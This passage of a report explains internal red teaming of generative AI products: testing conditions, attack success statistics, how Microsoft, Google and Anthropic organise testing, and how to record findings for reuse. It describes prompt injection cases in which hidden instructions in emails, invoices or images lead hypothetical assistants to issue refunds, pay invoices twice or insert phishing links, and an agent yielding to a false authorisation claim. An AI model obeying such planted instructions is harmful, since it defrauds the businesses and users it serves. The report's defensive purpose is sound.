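# Internal red teaming of generative AI: sharing test results across teams to prevent repeated failures

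## What internal red teaming is and what counts as a repeated failure

In internal red teaming, an organisation attacks its own generative AI products to find failures before customers or criminals do. Testers write prompts and plant documents, imitating both fraudsters and ordinary users who might cause a failure by accident. They record what goes wrong and report it to the product team, which maintains the system and must fix it. Many organisations now run several AI products at once, often on the same few models, so a failure that one team has found and fixed may remain undiscovered in another team's product. Pooling all teams' test results in one searchable repository lets each team learn from failures that others have found.

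### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or computer code, usually in response to a plain-language request called a prompt. Most text products run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the mechanism for managers and students. The model receives the text so far as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every token in a fixed vocabulary as a candidate for the next one and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a continuation of just twenty tokens has about 10<sup>94</sup> possible versions. A different draw near the start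 can change all the text that follows.

The same prompt can get a refusal on Monday and a harmful answer on Tuesday, even if nobody has changed the product. Engineers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the decoder always takes the most probable token, but *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) notes that practitioners have long known this does not guarantee identical answers. Servers process many users' requests in batches, the grouping affects the order of the arithmetic, and small rounding differences can change which token is chosen. The paper's experiments avoided batching by sending each request alone. Outputs then repeated token for token when the cache, a store of earlier computation that servers reuse to save time, was off, but could differ when it was on.

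The model may also change. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers sometimes put a new version behind an old name without telling anyone, so outputs shift even if the customer holds everything else fixed. Anyone who retests an old failure has to allow for this.

### Why a product is more than its model

The rest of this report uses an invented example, a retailer's support assistant called Parcel. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, fetches the refund policy from a document store and can issue small refunds by itself. Parcel consists of a language model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the retailer's developers place ahead of every request), filters that check what goes in and what comes out, the retrieved documents, and the tools for orders and refunds. It is an agent because it acts through tools and feeds the results back into the model.

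Each of these parts can fail, and so can the connections between them. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report from their work at Microsoft that two applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks. In one of their cases, testing only the model would have missed an outdated software component in an AI video service, through which an attacker could have reached the company's internal network.

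### The terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes red teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. Although "adversarial" can suggest that testers always act as attackers, Bullwinkel and colleagues also have theirs play users who mean no harm and trigger a failure by accident. They consider harmful content that appears this way probably worse than the same content deliberately extracted.

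Jailbreaks and prompt injections come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, which the model then follows. In the Microsoft team's example, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to a user whose assistant summarises emails, and the assistant puts a malicious link in the summary. NIST also uses "prompt injection" for instructions that a user types in to override the system prompt, and calls the hidden kind "indirect prompt injection". Here the term means only the hidden kind.

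A finding is a record of a failure and the conditions under which it occurred. For example, it might record which assistant gave out a link, what the link was, which email the assistant was processing, and the date. A weakness is the underlying flaw that made the failure possible, and one weakness can produce many findings. In this example, the weakness is that language models have difficulty telling their developers' instructions apart from the data they are processing.

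A scorer, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, decides whether an output counts as a failure. Testers can then compute an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure. This rate depends heavily on the test conditions, not only on the product. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods in which one method got a single try per request and the other got 392, with success meaning that at least one try worked. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. At *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, that chance is 98 percent, so an attack that rarely works on a single try is recorded as nearly always succeeding. The paper also reports an 83 percent success rate for harmful requests submitted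 without any jailbreak, fifty times each, to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, at a high temperature.

By the same formula, if a failure still occurs once in a hundred attempts after a fix, twenty retests will all pass about 82 percent of the time. It takes roughly 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Scorers also make errors. If a product's true failure rate is *α*, and the scorer catches a share *t* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable outputs, the expected measured rate is *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a scorer that is right on 80 percent of the outputs of each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60 and 46 percent, because the scorer flags outputs more readily on the first system (the figures work out to *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30) than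 on the second (*t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16). A team that changes scorers between the original test and the retest can therefore make a failure seem to return or disappear even though the product has not changed.

### Benchmarks and outside testers

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules that testers apply in the same way to every model. In red teaming, the tester adapts each attack to the model's last answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, but they can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming takes far more human effort and can find harms that nobody had a category for. It often produces an existence proof, which shows that a failure can happen but not how often.

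How strongly a benchmark can support a claim of safety depends on how often the harm occurs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a single test result can move a reasonable person's belief. If a harm is frequent enough, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size is strong evidence of safety, stronger than one reproduced failure is as evidence against it. Below a certain rate of harm, the reproduced failure is the stronger evidence, and no benchmark of feasible size can supply the required evidence of safety. Kaur checked eight existing test suites against this boundary and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This matters for pooled findings because a regression test is in form a very small benchmark. It stores a fixed version of an attack that someone improvised, and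 a team reruns it after each change to check that a fixed failure has not come back.

In internal testing, the organisation's own staff, or people working under its direction, attack the system, and the results belong to the organisation. External testers are independent researchers, auditors or members of the public. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between the two. An internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend something as drastic as blocking a release, while an external team may well recommend it but usually has no power to enforce it. The paper examines six exercises, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from a public hacking event. Testers found problems in all six, and no developer decided against release as a result. Internal teams can still help prevent repeated failures in ways that outsiders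 rarely can, because they can see what changed in the product between tests and speak directly to the team that is about to make the same mistake.

### Where the practice came from

By the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for the group that played the Soviet Union against a blue team representing the United States. Computer security later adopted the idea. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how some hackers went from being treated as outlaws to working as consultants. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify on security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported flaws. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, well before chatbots were widely used.

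The meaning of "red teaming" has broadened over time. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that red teaming began as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking and only later became a technical procedure. Some security professionals still object to using the term for tests of fairness or ethics. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined it broadly to include testing for discriminatory outputs as well as security holes, but his successor revoked the order in January 2025. In April 2025, ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, whose planned scope includes terminology and procedures for documenting and reporting findings.

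Calls to share the results are nearly as old as AI red teaming. In 2020, when few AI developers had red teams, a group of researchers urged them to run red teaming exercises and share their tools and best practices. The group imagined a community of red-team professionals from several organisations who would recognise common attacks and spread the cost. Shared resources for non-proprietary information could replace or supplement this community. The group also warned that if everyone worked together closely, they might all end up testing in the same way and feel safer than they were.

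Two years later, little of this had happened. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to attack language models at Anthropic and published all 38,961 attacks. They reported that most organisations doing such work had strong incentives to keep their findings to themselves, and that they had found no shared norms for releasing results and so had made the decision largely alone. The published data did not include a class of successful attacks that Anthropic staff had found through informal testing, in which the model plays a malevolent character. By 2024 sharing had improved only a little. Feffer and colleagues found that just half of their six exercises had led to the publication of any specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only Anthropic's crowdworker project had released its full set of attacks.

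All of that concerns sharing between organisations or with the public. Sharing between two teams in one company ought to be easier, since they have the same employer and mostly the same lawyers. If they don't share results, the company can suffer the same failure twice.

### Three kinds of repeated failure

Suppose the retailer's testers discover that an email with hidden instructions can make Parcel issue a refund without checking the order. The product team adds a line about refunds to the system prompt and a filter that strips out hidden text. Parcel passes the retest, and the team closes the case. The failure can still come back in three ways.

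**It returns in the same system.** Four months later Parcel's developers move to a newer model, drop the filter because it slows things down, and tidy up the system prompt. The old email works again. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues for repeating red teaming in cycles for this sort of reason, especially after an application's structure changes. A record helps if it lets somebody rerun the original attack under the original conditions. Parcel's team could keep that record itself, so a company-wide repository helps mainly when people leave or a product changes hands. It's also possible that the failure never went away, since a retest of only twenty attempts after the fix could have missed it.

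**The same weakness appears in another product.** The finance department builds Ledger, an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and schedules payments. Nobody on that team has worked on Parcel. A supplier hides instructions in an invoice, and Ledger pays it twice. Parcel's private notes didn't help because Ledger's team didn't know they existed. Pooling has the most to offer in cases like this, but how much it helps depends on how well findings apply to other products. NIST notes that some attacks carry over from one model to another while others apply to a single model and setting, and the Microsoft team found that applications built on the same model can differ widely in what breaks them. The exact email that fooled Parcel may not work on Ledger, so Ledger's team needs to know the underlying weakness, which is that documents from outside can carry instructions. They would not learn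 this from a bare list of prompts.

**A variant gets through.** Parcel's filter still strips hidden text, but an attacker puts the same instructions into a picture attached to the email. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a real case of this type. A model that accepts both text and images usually refused requests for illegal content in text, but often complied when testers laid malicious instructions over an image. Rerunning the stored email would not catch the variant, and repeated passes could give false comfort. A shared record might help by letting someone compare many findings, see what they have in common and test for that. This is the most speculative of the three benefits because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues concede, testers who have found a harmful prompt have little insight into why it worked or what other prompts would do the same.

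The kinds overlap, since a picture that fools Ledger is both a variant and a failure in another product. Whether a failure counts as a repeat depends on how broadly one describes the weakness. Almost nothing recurs if the description is "this sentence in this email", but if it is "language models follow instructions they find in data", every prompt injection since the first one is a repeat and no programme could ever show progress. A usable description lies between these, at a level where a product team could have acted on the earlier finding, such as "Parcel issues refunds based on text in a customer's email".

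Pooling test results may reduce some, all or none of the three kinds of repeated failure: a failure that returns in the same system, the same weakness in other products, and variants of known attacks.

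## Who tests, when they test and who fixes what they find

The people building Ledger are much more likely to hear about a failure in Parcel if someone works with both teams. Companies organise their testing in four main ways. They can set up one central red team, place testers inside each product team, have a central team train and equip testers across the company, or hire outsiders. Microsoft does all four at once, so in practice a large company has to choose which products get which kind of testing.

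### Four ways to organise the testing

A central red team tests products that other people build. Its members do not answer to the manager whose launch depends on the result, which makes it easier for them to report bad news. They also move from product to product, so they are the most likely to recognise a weakness in Ledger that they saw in Parcel last spring. But they have to learn each product from scratch and can take on only a few at a time, so somebody has to decide which ones they will skip.

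Testers inside a product team know about recent changes, such as a filter the developers dropped last week, and they can attack the product every day. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated version of this, in which the internal team constantly attacks Gemini, Google's main family of models. The company built the system because finding flaws by hand is slow and the models change quickly. Testing from inside is a good way to catch a failure that returns in the same system. But the testers are less independent because they share deadlines and managers with the developers, and their findings tend to stay in the team because they never work on other products.

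When a central team supports testers in the product teams, it writes the tools and guidance, trains the testers to use them, and tests the riskiest products itself. Coverage then grows with the number of people it trains. Every tester who uses the shared toolkit gets any new attack that the central team adds to it. Lessons from the product teams reach the central team less easily, because a tester has to take the time to report a finding that already has an owner and may already have a fix. Only the products that the central team tests get a tester who is independent of the product team.

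Contracted outsiders bring skills that the company lacks. The head of Haize Labs, a testing firm, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid the firm for red teaming. Google DeepMind had Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others test its models, including Gemini 3. Outsiders have no stake in the product's launch, but they depend on the company for fees and access. They start out knowing little about the product, and what they learn leaves with them unless the contract requires them to hand over full records.

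Hiring outsiders also creates a security problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, published in September 2026, roughly 50,000 contract workers could use Anthropic's models with the blocking turned off. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have gained access by taking a red-teaming job at a vendor. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so finding the flagged conversations later meant going back to the raw transcripts. A company that contracts out its testing should vet the testers itself and keep the logs on its own systems, both for safety and so that other teams can use the findings.

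### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft's programme is the best documented. The AI Red Team grew out of the company's existing red teaming, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that after its official start in 2018 it looked mainly for traditional security flaws. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, founder Ram Shankar Siva Kumar says the team had built a repository of its work and a good sense of how AI systems fail by the time it got early access to GPT-4 in 2022. Its tools, its classification of failures and its procedures then no longer worked, and it had to "start all over again". Findings recorded for one generation of the technology may therefore be of little use for the next.

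Generative AI also widened the red team's job. *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Ray, 2024) describes how Microsoft researchers who studied harm to society joined the security specialists. The combined team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others, and its members speak 17 languages between them.

By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. An operation is one planned test and may cover several related products. SC Media gives the mix as 45 percent apps and features, 24 percent models, 16 percent plugins (add-ons that connect a model to other software) and 15 percent copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three quarters of the work was therefore on software built around models, where a firm like the retailer would also do most of its testing.

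At first the testers worked by hand. This became impractical as products multiplied and the team took on more kinds of harm, so it built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that helps testers create prompts, run attacks and score the replies. Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024 and has since added a central way to share prompts and datasets across operations. People still do much of the judging. Microsoft considers language models capable of spotting hate speech but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and it leaves people to decide how a chatbot should treat a user in distress.

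The pace has since picked up. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists 67 operations in 2024, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists more than 100 in 2025. The central team still tests only a small part of what the company makes. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. That period only half overlaps with the 2025 count of operations, and one operation can cover several products, but a fair guess is that the red team tested around one in twenty of them.

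Microsoft explains in its 2025 report that its central red team, which operates independently of the product teams, tests the highest-risk systems. Product teams test the rest themselves, using tools and resources that the expert red teamers developed. The central team trained 1,500 security and AI professionals in 2024, some of them from outside the company. Since 2020, Microsoft has also had a network of "champions" in its divisions, who help colleagues apply its rules on responsible AI. These measures of effort show that the company tests a great deal, but not how many failures recurred.

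The red team identifies risks, and the product teams mitigate them. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, said in a 2025 episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation* that her team flags problems, measurement specialists examine them in full, and the product's developers fix them. Ray also says each issue goes first to a measurement team, which judges how serious it is, and then to the groups that deal with it.

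This division of work makes sense because developers know which change will break something else in the product, and testers who did not write a fix have no stake in declaring it a success. But a finding can sit in a queue because the people who care most about it are not the people who can act on it. Microsoft addresses this with a centrally managed review before release, which is supposed to verify that the product team has dealt with the risks. If a company divides the work this way without such a review, its product teams can treat the red team's reports as optional advice.

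### Google, Anthropic and other programmes

Google divides its red teaming by type of harm (Google, 2025). A dedicated AI Red Team does security-focused testing, which simulates real attacks, while Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abusive content, does content-focused testing. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a presentation by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues from several red teams at Google and DeepMind, calls this a "team of teams" approach. Microsoft merged its security and societal-harm testers, but CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) reports that the company's AI red team and conventional red team are still separate organisations, though they increasingly work together because agents combine both kinds of risk.

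Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain in *How Google Does It* that Google's AI Red Team compares its activity log with what the company's defenders noticed, which shows the defenders what they missed. The testers also write up their simulated attacks as "attack narratives" and share them with the relevant stakeholders and teams. These narratives are useful for teaching because they can show how several small flaws added up to a large one. However, they reach only the people considered relevant when they are sent. If Ledger's developers started work a month after Parcel's testers sent out their narrative, they would never have received it. Sending reports to a list of people therefore works best for products that already exist, and a team that starts later needs somewhere to look up earlier findings.

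Internal test results can delay a model's release at Anthropic. Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*, which draws on a TIME investigation, reports that a trial in February 2025 suggested a forthcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. Anthropic's frontier red team spent hours on the data in a hotel room and still could not say whether the model was safe. The company held the model back for ten days before releasing it.

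Anthropic also publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and dangers, with every release. In a February 2026 risk report, it said it expected to publish risk reports every three to six months. Any team in any company can read these documents, but they mostly cover the model and Anthropic's own safeguards, so a retailer that builds an assistant on Claude still has to test its own documents and tools.

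Microsoft has agreements with two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which test how its models behave when someone tries to misuse them and give the company feedback. Their evaluators include people with national security expertise. Over the past year Microsoft also used ten firms with general red teaming skills, plus eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

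### One operation from start to finish

Suppose the retailer now has a small central red team, and it is Parcel's turn. The table shows a workable division of labour, which follows Microsoft's and Google's practice where they have described it.

| Step | Who owns it | What comes from or goes to other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Red team lead, after talking to the product team | Earlier findings on similar products come in |
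| Scoping | Red team lead, with the product manager's agreement | Nothing |
| Testing | The testers | Nothing, unless a failure is urgent |
| Reporting | The testers write the report and someone else rates its severity | A short warning goes to teams with similar products |
| Handover and fix | The product team, or the owner of a shared component | A repair to a shared component reaches every product that uses it |
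| Retest | Someone who did not write the fix | The finding, the fix and the stored test go out together |

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from possible harms and working backwards to the attacks that could cause them. For Parcel, the harms might be a refund to the wrong person, one customer's address in another customer's email, or a callous reply to someone who is upset. A wrongful refund is only possible if Parcel relies on the contents of an email, so the testers can start by planting emails and try well-known jailbreaks later. The product team should contribute to the list but not have final approval, because a team that picks its own tests can leave out the awkward ones. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers, a Microsoft team that reviews sensitive uses of AI worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks. The product's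 developers then ran the evaluations.

The scope sets which version the testers may attack, which accounts they may use, and what is off limits. Google's rules limit its testers to systems that its parent company owns and manages. They may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and they never touch real customer data, so they create synthetic accounts to attack. Parcel's testers similarly need invented customers and refunds that move no money. Their copy of Parcel should otherwise match the real one, with the same filters and tools, or the failures they find may not occur in the version customers use.

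Testing with the safeguards switched off can still be useful. Microsoft did this in 2025 with MAI-Image-1, a model that generates images from text. The team first attacked the bare model, which produced some harmful images. It then turned on the text and image filters, ran its own set of hostile prompts, added further detectors for what got through, and repeated the exercise on a public benchmark. A final round on child safety led the team to make the filter stricter, which also blocked some harmless images. Testing in layers like this shows which safeguard stops harmful output, and another team needs to know that before it decides to drop one.

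All this has to happen early enough for a fix to be possible. Westerhoff's team works with developers before anything ships. At Anthropic, worrying results that arrived close to a launch led to the ten-day delay. The retailer could plan one full operation before Parcel's release and a smaller one whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or lets Parcel read a new kind of document. It could also release Parcel in stages, so that problems surface while fewer people are using it. Microsoft did this with Copilot Cowork, which it offered to a limited early-access programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

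Testers need to log every attempt during the test, including the ones that fail, so that the team can calculate an attack success rate afterwards. Google requires a detailed activity log because it also protects testers if anyone questions what they did and lets defenders tell an exercise from a real attack.

*AIRT Wrapped*, a 2024 talk by Bryan, one of the Microsoft team's leads, reported hundreds of findings from about 100 systems in a year. Product teams cannot fix everything at once, so each finding needs a severity rating. Somebody other than the tester should assign it, because a tester who spent a week on an attack is not the best judge of how much it matters. The first warning to other teams should go out at this stage, before there is a fix. If Ledger launches next week, its developers need to know now that hidden instructions in a document can trigger a payment. The warning can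 leave out the working attack.

Before handing the finding over, the red team has to establish who is responsible for the weakness. In TechTarget Japan's *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* (2026), Jason Ross, a product security specialist at Salesforce who has red teamed generative AI for about four years, distinguishes two kinds of attack. Some defeat the safety features that the model's provider built in. Others target the system prompt and the surrounding software, which belong to the company that deploys the model, and Ross regards these attacks as the real security risk for businesses. The retailer cannot retrain a model it rents, but it can report the first kind of failure to the provider and put its own filter in front of the model. It has to repair the second kind itself.

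Where a fix is made also determines which products become safer. Parcel's developers can make only Parcel safer by adding a line to its system prompt, but the people who run the company's shared email filter can improve it for every product behind it, including those whose developers never read the finding. Westerhoff mentions platform-security staff who build such mitigations at scale, and says her team wants developers to solve the underlying pattern as well as the single example. For Copilot Cowork, Microsoft made the agent ask for approval before any action that sends or changes content, unless the user had already given permission in the original instructions. Similarly, an employee could approve every Parcel refund that is based on the text of an email. This would also limit the damage from later variants of the attack, because it does not depend on recognising the attack's wording,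 although a tired employee may approve a bad refund.

The next step is a retest, which runs the original attack and some variants of it enough times to catch a failure that is now rare but still happens. Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attack and repair, which they call break-fix cycles, over a single pass. Microsoft now has a tool for part of this work, called RAMPART. IT Brief Australia describes it as turning red team findings into repeatable tests. If Parcel passes the retest, its developers keep the attack as a regression test.

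The red team lead should send out the full lesson at this point, because the fix has only now been shown to work. Parcel's developers have finished once Parcel passes, and they have little incentive to spend an afternoon explaining the problem to the finance department. Lessons are easier to pass on when the same people are responsible for the next product. The Microsoft team behind MAI-Image-1 applied what it had learned to MAI-Image-2, released in spring 2026. After the first launch, it also built a testing platform that now contributes to the company's wider library of safety tests. People who never worked on images can learn from such a library.

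### Three products or a hundred

If each AI product needs one full test a year and two smaller ones after major changes, a firm with three products needs nine tests a year. A very small central team can manage that, get to know all three products well, and tell each product team in person what went wrong in the other two. Placing testers in every product team would cost more and make the testers less independent, for little extra coverage. Some firms of this size will not want a permanent red team, and Pete Bryan of Microsoft accepts that not every organisation will have one. These firms can train one person who works outside the product teams and hire specialists before a risky launch, as long as the trained person keeps the records.

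On the same assumption, a firm with a hundred products needs 300 operations a year, nearly three times what Microsoft's central team reported for 2025. It needs trained testers in the product teams and a central team that equips them and attacks the riskiest products and the shared components itself. Outsiders can fill gaps in languages and specialist subjects. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* gives this as the reason for its new alliance with outside researchers. Nobody can know all hundred products or remember which ones failed and how, so lessons can no longer spread by conversation. The firm needs written findings that someone unfamiliar with the product can search and understand.

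## Recording a finding so that another team can use it

Suppose the retailer also runs Satchel, an assistant that summarises employees' email. A tester finds that Satchel will put a stranger's link into a summary. She posts a screenshot in a chat channel with the words "Satchel can be hacked by email". Ledger's developers have good reason to worry when they see the post, because Ledger also reads documents from strangers, but they can't do much with a screenshot.

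### What a screenshot leaves out

The picture does not show which model Satchel was running, what its system prompt contained or which filters were on. It also does not show whether the link appeared on the first try or the two hundredth, or what the tester would have counted as a pass, such as whether a summary could mention the link if it warned against it.

Some of these gaps remain even when the tester shares the exact prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester with one harmful output does not know how often that prompt, or a similar one, will produce it again. For many kinds of content, people also need a detailed written policy before they can agree that the output is harmful. Ordinary security flaws are easier to pass on because they can usually be reproduced and explained, and their severity is fairly easy to judge. For chatbots that talk to people in distress, the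 Microsoft team has been drafting guidelines with psychologists, sociologists and doctors. The drafts describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity. If a tester names the guideline she used, someone in another department can apply the same standard.

Official reporting forms often have the same gaps as the screenshot. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts and compared 12 forms and proposed formats for reporting AI flaws to developers, public databases and government agencies. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, since the same model may run on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Of these details, most of the forms include only the model's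 name.

A single screenshot of an agent can mislead in either direction. In one case in *GreyZone* (2026), which studies attacks on applications that can act, an agent refused a request but later accepted a false claim of authorisation. A screenshot of the refusal would have looked like a pass. An agent can also sound cooperative and then fail to do what the attacker wants. In a banking test, the attack counted as successful only if a transaction went through. *GreyZone* recommends pairing an explicit success criterion with a trace of how far each attack got. Ledger's team would need both to tell an assistant that talks about paying a false invoice from one that pays it.

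### Microsoft's scheme

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each failure under five headings.

- **System:** the whole model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person the tester is imitating.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** how the attack works. A tactic is a broad stage, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a method, such as a jailbreak. The procedure is the set of steps that reproduces the attack.
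- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the resulting harm, such as stolen data or illegal content.

Where possible, the team matches tactics and techniques to two public catalogues from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and all except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have a counterpart in ATT&CK.

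Every ATLAS entry has a number, which helps teams find records of the same attack under different names. Microsoft calls instructions hidden in an email "cross-prompt injection", while NIST calls them "indirect prompt injection". ATLAS lists them under AML.T0051.001, so a search for that number finds records that use either name. The catalogue keeps changing, though. The Microsoft paper, from January 2025, refers to the tactic "ML Model Access", which MITRE has since renamed. In November 2025 MITRE added a type of prompt injection triggered by a user's action or a system event. One project, which MITRE (2026) described in May, helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A record should therefore give the catalogue's version along with the number.

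The catalogues fit less well when there is no attacker. Two of Microsoft's five published cases involve ordinary users. In one, testers checked an image generator for bias by requesting pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender, running each prompt 50 times, and labelling the results by hand. In the other, they played users in distress. That case's record lists the tactic as "Defense Evasion", which describes what a role-playing tester does but hardly what a user with depression is doing. The technique, "LLM Roleplaying", has no catalogue number.

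The record still needs a separate field for the actor, because the actor affects both the fix and its urgency. If a colleague's email asks its reader to ignore last month's figures, Satchel might drop them from the summary even though nobody meant any harm. A filter for hostile wording would not catch that email, and the failure could happen every day without an attacker.

The weakness is the part of the record that carries over best to other products. The procedure depends on the details of email. The impact depends on what the product can do, so hidden instructions produce a bad link in Satchel, a refund in Parcel and a payment in Ledger. The weakness is the same in all three, and a developer who reads about it can check for it in a product the tester has never seen.

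This only works if the entry is specific, and most of Microsoft's published examples are not. In three of the five, the stated cause is insufficient or improper safety training, and in a fourth it is "model bias". Neither gives another product team anything to look for. The fifth, from the video service with the outdated component, cites CWE-918, a numbered entry in a public list of software weaknesses that any engineer can look up and check for. Few weaknesses in language models have such a precise label, so the tester usually has to describe the design choice that let the failure happen. "Satchel shows links from the model's output without checking them" is a good entry because Ledger's developers could find out in an afternoon whether Ledger does the same. One attack may exploit several weaknesses, and each should have its own line because each may need a different fix.

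The scheme describes what happened but not how often it happened, who judged it or who will fix it. Only the image-bias case gives a number of attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues invite other teams to use the parts they find helpful and build tools that make findings easier to summarise, track and communicate. The record below keeps their headings and adds the missing details.

### A poor record and a good one

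The poor record of the Satchel finding reads, in full: "Satchel can be hacked by email. Got it to show a phishing link. Severity high. See screenshot." The table lists the fields of a reusable record and fills them in for the same finding.

| Field | What to enter | Entry for Satchel |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Release number and how the tester reached it | Satchel 2.3, test copy, staff web page |
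| Model and version | Supplier's exact name for it, any special mode, test date | Rented model, October 2026 version, standard mode; 16 November 2026 |
| System instructions | Full text, or a link to a stored copy | System prompt 14, stored with the release |
| Settings and safeguards | Temperature, filters, and the tools and data within reach | Temperature 0.7; spam and output filters on; can read mail but not send it |
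| Intended behaviour | What the product should have done | Summarise the message without obeying it |
| Actor | Attacker or ordinary user, and the access needed | A scammer who knows an employee's address |
| Tactic and technique | Catalogue numbers and version | Initial Access (AML.TA0004); indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001); ATLAS 2026.07 |
| Procedure | The steps in words, and where the exact input is | A delivery notice also contains text, invisible to the employee, that asks for a link in the summary. Message held in the restricted store |
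| Weakness | Each flaw on its own line, as a design choice | (1) Satchel gives the model strangers' text together with its own instructions. (2) Satchel shows links from the model's output without checking them |
| Impact | The harm that could follow | An employee clicks and loses a password or installs malware |
| Success criterion | The exact result that counts as a failure of the product | The planted address appears in the summary as a working link |
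| Attempts and successes | Totals, partial results and a comparison without the attack | 40 attempts: 14 working links, 9 mentions without a working link, 17 clean. Same notice without the hidden text: 0 of 40 |
| Scorer and version | Person, rule or model, and any check on it | Link-matching rule, version 1; a tester read all 80 summaries and agreed with it |
| Severity | Rating, reason and who gave it | High, because one click is enough; rated by the security duty manager |
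| Mitigation | What the fix is and whether it is in place | Show only links to approved sites; not yet built |
| Owner | A named person | Satchel's lead developer |
| Retest date | A date, and any event that should bring it forward | 14 December 2026, or any change of model |
| Other products | Those that may share each weakness, and whether anyone has checked | (1) Parcel, confirmed by the refund finding; Ledger, unchecked. (2) Parcel, unchecked |
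| Unknowns | What the tester did not try | Attachments; languages other than English |

Ledger's developers can start from the "Other products" row, read the first weakness, and ask for the stored message to adapt to an invoice. They can also judge how far to trust the count. Fourteen successes in 40 attempts is 35 percent, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 22 to 50 percent. Margins are always wide in tests this small, a caution given in the statistical work that Kaur builds on. The comparison run matters because if harmless delivery notices had also produced the planted link, the hidden text could not have been the cause.

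Nineteen fields are a lot to fill in after a long day of testing. In their consultations, Longpre and colleagues found that people who report flaws want short forms, while those who have to act on the reports want long ones. Their form requires six fields, offers up to 30, and shows some questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. Security researchers who tried early versions on real flaws they had found complained, among other things, that they could not answer "unknown". Without that option, people either guess or leave the field blank, and readers can't tell what the blank means.

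An internal record should first capture information that can't be recovered later, such as which version of a rented model answered on 16 November, or what the system prompt contained before a developer edited it. The team can work out the severity, the owner and the list of similar products the following week. The test software should automatically save the versions, settings, inputs and outputs for every attempt, so that the tester only has to write the parts that need thought.

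### Why two teams' success rates often cannot be compared

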